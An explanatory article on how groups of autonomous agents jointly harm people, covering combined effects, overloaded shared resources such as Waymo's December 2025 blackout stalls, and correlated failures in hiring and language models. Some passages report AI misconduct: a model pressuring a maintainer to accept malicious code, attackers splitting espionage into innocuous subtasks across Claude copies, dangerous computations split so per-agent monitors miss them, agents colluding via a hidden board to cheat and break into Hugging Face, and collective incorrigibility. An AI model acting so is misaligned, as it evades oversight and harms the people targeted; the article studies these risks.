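# How several autonomous agents acting together affect people: causes, analysis and safeguards

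## What a combined effect is

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents can be physical, like warehouse robots and driverless cars, or software, like a program that sets prices for an online shop or a language model that reads its user's email and books their travel. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) cites a definition from thirty years earlier, in which Wooldridge and Jennings gave an intelligent agent four properties: autonomy, reactivity (it responds to changes around it), pro-activeness (it pursues its goal without waiting for a prompt) and social ability (it deals with other agents and with people). An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and can stop it.

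Agents usually work in a shared environment, which is any place that several agents and people use, such as a road, a market, a network, a set of records or a room. The agents often have different operators. When one agent changes the environment, the other agents and the people have to cope with the change, so several agents together can harm people even when none of them would have done so alone.

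Much of this harm consists of side effects, which are consequences of an agent's actions that are neither required by its goal nor measured by it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a driverless car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. The car is minimising travel time and its model of the world does not include wet pedestrians, so it may be performing perfectly by its own measure.

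Those pedestrians are bystanders because the car neither carries them nor communicates with them. Agents also affect the people they serve or address. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention cars that swerved left and right to find their lane but rarely prompted the driver to take over, which can frighten a driver on a hilly road. The person addressed may not be a customer. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), recounts a security test in which an Anthropic model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A third group, supervisors, watch agents, correct them and step in when something goes wrong. Constant oversight and requests for feedback can overload them. One person can have more than one of these roles, such as a worker who supervises a robot in the morning and walks past it as a bystander in the afternoon.

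### Three robots and a corridor

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a warehouse in which robots move shelves between two locations. When several robots take large shelves through a narrow corridor at once, people can no longer get through. Each robot's model contains everything it needs to move shelves well, but nothing about this combined effect.

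Suppose three robots each carry a large shelf. One robot in the corridor harms nobody, because workers can still get past it, but two or three there at the same time block the workers for 6 minutes.

Let H(S) be the harm that results when the set S of agents acts and the other agents do nothing, with H = 0 when none acts. The combined effect is the part of the outcome that is missing when you add up the effects of each agent acting alone:

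combined effect = H(all) − [H(agent 1 alone) + H(agent 2 alone) + … + H(agent n alone)]

For the corridor, the combined effect is 6 − (0 + 0 + 0) = 6. This is the whole blockage, so an inspector who watched the robots one at a time and added up the results would get zero.

Two robots are enough to block the corridor, and a third does not make the blockage worse. So when all three are there, sending any one away does not free the workers. This makes it awkward to divide the 6 minutes among the robots.

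Three ventilation fans, by comparison, each add 2 units of noise. Two make 4 units and all three make 6, so the combined effect is 6 − (2 + 2 + 2) = 0. The workers still hear 6 units of noise, and they may mind that more than they mind the corridor. A combined effect of zero only means that measuring the fans one at a time would have found all of the harm.

The answer also depends on which harm one measures. Suppose the fans run for 10 minutes, and the workers can hear a forklift's reversing alarm only when the noise is at most 5 units. Someone who counts the minutes when the workers can't hear the alarm gets a different result from the same three fans.

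| Machines running | Robots: minutes the corridor is impassable | Fans: units of noise | Fans: minutes the alarm is inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Any two | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| **Combined effect** | **6** | **0** | **10** |

The effect has to be measured on a scale where addition makes sense. Decibels don't work because three fans of 70 decibels each come to about 75 together, and the formula would give a meaningless result of roughly −135. A negative result can be valid, though, when harms overlap. If each of two robots alone would block the same door for 5 minutes, and together they block it for the same 5 minutes, the combined effect is −5 minutes.

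A value of H also means little until someone specifies what the other agents do when one acts "alone". In the warehouse, parking the other two robots is enough. In a market, removing every rival shop would give the remaining one a monopoly, and its pricing program would probably charge more than before. The sensible comparison there is to keep the rivals open and have a person set their prices.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as one agent, so anyone who uses it has to choose the list of agents first. If a single program steers all three robots, an engineer could reasonably call the fleet one agent. H(all) then equals H(that agent alone) and the combined effect is zero, even though the workers still wait the same 6 minutes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat a group as a unified agent, and gives a well-synchronised team as the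 intuitive case.

### Why safety does not carry over from members to the group

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. Being made of metal is compositional, because a fleet of metal robots is a metal fleet. Leaving room for a worker to pass in a corridor is not compositional, because each robot can leave enough room on its own while any two together block the way.

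One proof that safety is not compositional uses only two software agents. Agent A sends a number to agent B and stops. Agent B runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number, and otherwise does nothing. Alone, neither agent runs the program, because A only sends a number and B never receives one. Together, they cause it to run only if A sends the number that triggers B.

It also follows that certifying agents one by one cannot allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Suppose A1 matches B1 and A2 matches B2. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so a list of approved agents that allows every safe pair must include all four. But that list also allows A1 and B1, which are unsafe together. A stricter list could leave out every B, though this would exclude some harmless pairs.

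B is arguably a trap that any competent examiner would find. In this proof, "safe in isolation" covers every starting input but no messages from other agents, so an examiner who fed B a long enough series of numbers would eventually set it off. Another of Franco and Gershenson's constructions is harder to dismiss, because it splits a dangerous computation into two parts, neither equivalent to the whole, and gives them to different agents. A monitor attached to one agent has access only to that agent's part, and even a monitor that could recognise the full dangerous program perfectly would let both parts through.

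A group of agents can have a property that none of its members has, and people have already exploited this. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to break a cyber espionage campaign into subtasks for other copies of Claude. Each subtask looked harmless, but together the copies carried out espionage.

A group can also lack a property that every member has. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can be individually corrigible, meaning ready to let people correct them or shut them down, but collectively incorrigible. In the warehouse, each robot might halt on command, but if the other two then picked up its shelf, the job the supervisor wanted to stop would continue.

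Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reaches the same conclusion with what may be the smallest possible example. One agent has capability u, another has capability v, and anyone who has both gets a forbidden capability f. Neither agent can reach f alone. Spera also found this "both at once" structure in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks in which software combines several tools. Nearly all of these combinations could be harmless, so the figure doesn't measure harm. Spera also has a commercial interest in the problem, as an employee of a company with a provisional patent on the checking method. The proofs show that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but not how often this happens.

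### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three types, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it in a driving simulation by training one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The models are old and the experimenters built in the clash deliberately, so the 77.5% failure rate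 does not predict what would happen on real roads. But the experiment does show that agents can block an emergency vehicle when each follows a convention that would work if everybody followed it.

Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but are not completely opposed. The term has a broad meaning here and covers any outcome that one party could have improved on without making another worse off. Examples include war and a digital assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

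Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically at the expense of a third party. The standard case is firms keeping prices high together. Hammond and colleagues point out that with simple pricing programs, it may be hard to ascribe any intention to collude.

The corridor example doesn't fit any of these types well. All three robots deliver their shelves, none gains at another's expense, and they are not cooperating. It counts as miscoordination only if a clear corridor is one of the robots' goals, and the problem arose because it wasn't. The three types are based on the agents' goals, which may not include a bystander's interests. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some group failures come from incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with the agents' goals, and they discuss those separately, under risk factors.

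### Are these just design faults?

A sceptic can accept every calculation so far and still argue that most of the harms researchers call "emergent" are ordinary design faults. Rustagi and Saisubramanian themselves attribute joint side effects to incomplete models. A rule that only one large shelf may enter the corridor at a time would remove the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a similar gap in the model used by driverless cars in Boston, which stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. Engineers fixed this by adding the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds.

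Spera grants that the underlying mathematics is old and that security engineers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. Franco and Gershenson grant that a system of agents, looked at whole, is just a bigger agent. When a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the agents encouraged one another through a hidden message board, but some of the fault lay in the individual agents and in how OpenAI ran them. Anderson thinks the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task, and notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those evaluations and was using models with weakened refusals.

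So the sceptic is right about many cases, including the corridor, but it can be hard to say whose design is faulty. If one company built all three robots and drew the floor plan, the answer is easy. If three companies each supply one robot, each can show that its robot harms nobody on its own, and none of their specifications contains the missing rule. *Worse Together* (2026) argues that software is moving towards the second arrangement, because different people's agents already meet in shared code repositories and even in group food orders, may serve users with competing goals, and do not always have a team lead to resolve problems.

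Side effects also look more predictable in hindsight, which makes the sceptic's case seem stronger than it is. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that developers could anticipate some side effects, but others appear only in use. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that surfaced only after the product went on sale in Asia. Even an ordinary fault can go undetected when agents are tested only one at a time.

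The definition leaves open whether a harm is emergent. Given a harm, a list of agents and a meaning for "alone", it determines how far the sum of the separate effects falls short of the whole. It does not determine who is to blame, how serious the harm is or what caused it. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) criticize research on groups of agents generally for this last limitation: naming or even observing a collective effect does not show whether it appears only above a certain group size, depends on the agents deciding one after another rather than simultaneously, or could be suppressed by a small change in the rules. The corridor's 6 minutes could come from shelves that are too wide, a schedule that sends the robots through together, or the lack of a passing place, and each would need a different repair.

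## Overloading a shared resource

The warehouse corridor has room for one large shelf, and a second shelf blocks it. Most shared resources fail less abruptly. A road, a website or a team of telephone operators can serve more and more users with little sign of trouble, until a small further increase makes everybody wait.

Each agent uses a little of a limited resource, such as an operator's time. Its goal covers only its own task, so it does not account for the delay it causes others, and it has no reason to use less while waits are short. As more agents need the resource, or need it at the same moment, the load approaches capacity and waiting time begins to rise much faster than the load. Other people who depend on the resource also wait longer, even if they have nothing to do with the agents.

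### How waiting time rises

The simplest formula for this comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity rate − arrival rate)

The time in the system includes the wait and the service. The capacity rate is how many requests one server can handle in an hour, and the arrival rate is how many come in per hour. The formula holds if requests arrive at random and independently of one another, handling times also vary at random, and the arrival rate stays below the capacity rate long enough for the queue to settle.

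Take an invented help desk that handles 60 requests an hour. All its figures are illustrative.

| Requests arriving per hour | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 58 | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 60 minutes |
| 100 | no stable average: the backlog grows by 40 an hour |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 50 adds less than 5 minutes to the average wait, but going from 50 to 58 adds 24 minutes. Random arrivals come in bunches. A desk with time to spare can clear the backlog between bunches, but a desk that is busy for 58 minutes in every 60 rarely has time to.

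Nearly all of the delay caused by an extra request falls on other callers. At 58 requests an hour, the callers together spend 58 × 30 = 1,740 minutes in the system for every hour the desk is open. One more request an hour raises this to 59 × 60 = 3,540 minutes. The new caller spends 60 of the additional 1,800 minutes, and the other 58 callers spend the rest, so an agent that counts only its own time underestimates the time its request adds by a factor of 30.

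This is a combined effect in the sense defined earlier. Suppose 58 agents each send one request an hour. If each agent used the system alone, its request would spend about a minute in the system, for a total of 59 minutes across all 58. When they all use it together, their requests take a total of 1,740 minutes, so the combined effect is 1,681 minutes. An inspector who tested the agents one at a time would measure less than 4% of the 1,740 minutes.

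The formula no longer applies above capacity, because the queue keeps growing. A short surge can also cause delays long after it ends. With 100 arrivals an hour, 120 requests are waiting after three hours. If arrivals then drop back to 50, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes another twelve hours to clear.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing (Waymo, 2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC authorises robotaxi companies to carry passengers in the state.

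Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote operator to confirm that it can safely go ahead, and waits in place for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked during smaller outages. The check makes sense for a single car, since an operator usually replies promptly.

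The rule worked for several hours in this outage too. Some signals were dark by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them in the early afternoon. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and operators took longer to reply. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and did more to park its cars or recall them to its depots.

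KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing the following March that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the country. The timing of requests matters more here than the total number of staff. The queue formula assumes that requests are independent, and on an ordinary day one car's need for help has little to do with another's. During a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason, so the assumption fails.

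The stalled cars also got in one another's way. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive could clear a car to move while another car still blocks it.

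Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The Voice of San Francisco confirmed with the company that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals and some came from ordinary traffic. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

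### Who had to wait

The fullest record of the effects on other people is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 incidents involved several cars.

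A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo before other crews could get in. Stalled Waymos also held up seven public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers then called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive, telling her at 5:46 p.m. that one of her cars was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The overload had spread from the remote operators to the hotline and then to the dispatchers, who were already taking about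 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

Most of those extra calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and the SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the blackout from those of the stranded cars. It also believes its count of incidents is too low, because staff put other work ahead of paperwork. Nobody can calculate a combined effect from these records, but they do establish individual cases in which cars delayed emergency crews.

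Reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A backlog would produce this pattern. Waymo stopped accepting new rides but let trips in progress finish, so many cars were still on streets that had become harder to drive on. Some reports may also have come in late.

### What went wrong, according to Waymo, Koopman and Smith

Waymo mainly blames the gridlock on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. It says that the cars drove correctly and that the confirmation check had not kept up with the size of the fleet. It told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking on driverless passenger services.

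Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, gives much the same explanation but is more critical of the company. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also pointed out that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

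By Waymo's timeline, following Koopman's advice would have brought the suspension forward by less than an hour, from 5:55 to about 5 p.m. The city's records suggest there were earlier signs. The first fire crew met a Waymo blocking traffic at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the hotline at roughly 3 p.m. A run of calls from emergency dispatchers is a good reason to check whether a fleet is about to stall, even though one badly placed car does not prove that it is.

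Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested three explanations before Waymo gave its own, and labelled them as speculation. The blackout might have cut the cars off from their operators, the cars might have rejected the operators' suggestions, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded capacity. A poor system could cause far longer delays than the shortage of operators alone. Waymo later described slow answers, which fits the third explanation best. The company also told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system to put urgent problems first, which suggests the old arrangements were inadequate, though Waymo has not said so.

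More generally, Smith argues that companies may treat each car as independent when the cars form a system. He also questions whether a car should be classified as level 4, the grade for cars that can reach safety without a person's help, if it pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not. If cars pulled over before asking for help, a slow answer would still inconvenience their passengers but would disrupt traffic much less.

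The three explanations of the jam are compatible, but they differ on what a company should prepare for. Waymo describes the outage as a novel challenge, while Koopman and Smith say an operator in San Francisco should expect widespread loss of power. Koopman and Smith's case seems stronger, because the city has planned for a major earthquake for years and Waymo had already seen the check in use during smaller outages.

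### Repairs and regulation

Waymo has since taken steps to reduce requests for remote assistance and increase its capacity to handle them. It can now mark a region as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, its product manager told the March hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote assistance at dark lights. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals surge, so that staff can step in before a backlog forms. Waymo also said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, which would raise capacity, but gave the hearing no numbers.

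The changes to the cars deal with dark traffic lights, but the next surge may have another cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymos sat in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Lurie asked the state what could be done (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

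Outsiders have had trouble checking how much spare capacity Waymo has. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company declined to give the number of stalled cars at a CPUC conference in January 2026, calling it a trade secret. It released the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing it apologised and took responsibility for its poor communication with the city, but SFCTA reports that it would not disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic. The published figures also omit how many requests the operators received and how fast they answered, the two inputs to the queue formula.

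San Francisco asked the CPUC to make companies draw up emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test those plans with local agencies, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. A state law partly meets these requests by requiring companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. To meet that standard during a disaster, a company needs hotline staff who are idle most of the time, because a hotline that runs close to capacity on a normal day can't handle a surge in calls.

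In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into more of California, after asking the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, because they were deciding only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the rules. The Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on the road, and wider policy questions belong in the rulemaking. The patient waiting for the ambulance was not a Waymo passenger, and a review of the passenger safety plan is poorly suited to considering the risk to such people.

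### When repeated requests create the load

In the blackout, most of the extra demand began outside the fleet, but agents can also overload a resource by requesting it too often. Suppose the help desk receives 50 requests an hour and answers them in 6 minutes on average. If every agent starts sending each request twice to improve its chances, and the desk has to process both copies, arrivals rise to 100 an hour. That is 40 more than the desk can handle, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour even though the agents need no more done than before.

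*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an extreme version of this. Researchers asked language-model agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

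Anthropic attributes the flood to similarity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, as the next section discusses. But similarity may not be necessary for a flood. If places go to whoever asks at the right moment, an agent that asks once a minute loses to one that asks every second, so even very different agents would have reason to ask more often. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a run with a mixture of models, or with a queue that gave no advantage to frequent requests.

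The 117 also doesn't measure the harm the flood caused, because Anthropic picked out one run and did not report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood. The experiment does show that capable agents can behave this way without being told to compete so aggressively. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on the model's willingness to collaborate. Rate limits and reservations, which a later section covers, would not require the agents to agree.

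### Crawlers on public websites

Crawlers, programs that automatically follow links and download what they find, already put this kind of load on websites that people use every day. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images and other media. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by foundation staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), describes rapidly growing demand for the library's 144 million files. According to the post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*, the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models.

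Counting requests understates the burden because some requests take more work than others. The Foundation keeps popular material in several data centres and passes only requests for less popular material on to a central one, as heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* explained. Human readers mostly want the same things at the same time, while crawlers work through everything, including pages that hardly anybody reads, so a larger share of crawler requests reaches the central data centre. Crawlers also send requests to the Foundation's bug tracker and code review platform, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. In the queue formula, crawlers raise the arrival rate and lower the capacity rate, because the average request takes more work.

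Readers noticed the result after former US president Jimmy Carter died. Many people went to watch a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour, heise online reported. The Foundation blamed the crawlers, saying its systems can normally cope with a rush of human visitors. This is the Foundation's own diagnosis, and the slowdown also required the human rush. But the formula does predict such a slowdown when other users have already taken a system's spare capacity, because an increase in demand that the system could once have absorbed now makes people wait.

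## Many agents making the same decision

The Waymo cars stalled together because a single blackout affected them all. This was a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because they share a model, data, instructions or a triggering event. Such failures can also happen on an ordinary day. For example, three warehouse robots that run the same route planner will tend to choose the same corridor at the same moment and block it.

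Agents that run the same model will usually give the same wrong answer to the same input. Different models can share a blind spot if they were trained on the same data, even when different companies built them. Shared instructions can have this effect too. If two unrelated models are instructed to reject anyone with a year missing from their employment history, both will turn away a parent who spent that year at home with a baby.

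### Five employers

Suppose five employers each use a program to screen job applications, and each program wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. Every applicant applies to all five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a good applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, which is about 3 good applicants in 10,000. If the programs are identical, they all reject the same 20%, or 2,000 in 10,000.

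| Wrong rejections | Good applicants, independent errors | Good applicants, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 80% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.64% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 20% |
| **Average per good applicant** | **1** | **1** |

Identical programs and different programs make the same number of wrong rejections on average, and identical ones let more good applicants pass every screening. But most people need only one job, so a first wrong rejection harms them much less than a fifth one does.

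An auditor who tests one program, or all five separately, will find an error rate of 20% for each in either column. To tell the columns apart, the auditor has to run the same applicants through all five programs and count how many fail every one. If one employer uses its program and the other four read every application without error, nobody is shut out. In the terms of the first section, the separate effects therefore add up to zero, and the combined effect is the whole 20%.

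This can matter even when the programs aren't identical. Suppose one shared fault makes all five reject the same 1% of good applicants, and the rest of each program's errors are independent. Only a twentieth of each program's errors are then shared, and the correlation between any two programs' errors is 0.04. Yet about 1.03% of good applicants are rejected by all five, 32 times as many as if all the errors were independent.

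Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it with a ratio:

homogenisation = observed rate of failing everywhere / rate expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as chance would predict. For the five identical programs, the value is 20% / 0.032% = 625.

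One study used credit, census and law school records to test whether sharing training data makes models more likely to fail the same people. It compared models for different prediction tasks that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing the sample generally produced more people whom every model got wrong, although the models' error rates were nearly the same either way. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

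Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. On photographs of faces, separate models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a common one. The researchers suspect that the common model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning the peculiarities of one small dataset. Knowing that two systems share a component is therefore not enough to predict how much their errors overlap.

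### When a better ranking leads to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do damage even when nothing unusual happens.

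In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can make its own ranking, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate ranking that a vendor offers to both.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the ranking's second choice. Its own ranking would give it another chance to spot a candidate the vendor underrated. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, this chance has some value, so a firm gains by switching to the vendor's ranking only if that ranking is better than its own by a certain margin.

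A firm that switches also tends to take a better candidate when it goes first, which leaves a weaker pool for its rival. It ignores this harm, just as an agent calling the help desk ignores the delay it causes other callers. For some levels of accuracy, each firm therefore does better by switching whatever the other does, but when both switch, both make worse hires on average than if neither had.

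The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less than with independent rankings, and in another with three firms, each firm's expected benefit fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a system makes no difference. The theorem shows that a more accurate shared system can make hiring worse, but not that it usually does. It also concerns losses to employers, whereas outcome homogenisation is about the people they turn away.

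### Four million job applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for outcome homogenisation in real decisions. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play a set of online games, and a program for each position compares their play with that of current employees. The vendor reuses the results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant in later applications.

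Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is also more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

The researchers then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. All of them passed at least 52 models, but people don't apply for every position. If they applied for more of the kinds of positions that similar applicants chose, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

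These figures are not directly comparable with the 20% in the five-employer example, because the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. Strong applicants tend to pass everywhere and weak ones to fail everywhere, even if every employer uses a different method, which alone would push the count above chance. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where total rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality, so the comparison can't show how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

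### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

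Models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions and not from anything the models share. This distinction doesn't help an applicant whom every model misjudges, but it does affect the remedy, because changing vendors won't help much if the case itself misleads any capable model.

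More recent models still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is about 2.5 times the 2.1% that a statistical model predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Chen also proves that the average correlation between pairs can't determine how often a group of three or more all fail, much as a pairwise correlation of 0.04 hid the shared fault in the hiring example. The paper is a preprint, the 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

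Other tasks give very different figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, someone who consults all three models gets much less than three independent opinions.

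By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models correlated at 0.90 on average. The model versions may differ between the two papers, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.12 is large enough to suggest that no single number describes how independent two companies' models are, so their independence has to be measured on the task at hand.

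### Eighteen agents and one branch name

Anthropic saw agents make the same choice even when their options were almost unlimited, unlike in a multiple-choice test, where there are only a few wrong answers. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and name it anything. Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

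In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everybody does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The agents could communicate. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar agents could also do well by all cooperating. But if players differ, a few may keep cooperating after others stop, whereas identical players can all stop at once.

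Anthropic attributes this to agents being "low variance". Agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context, so when these match, their actions tend to match too. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all be copies of Claude.

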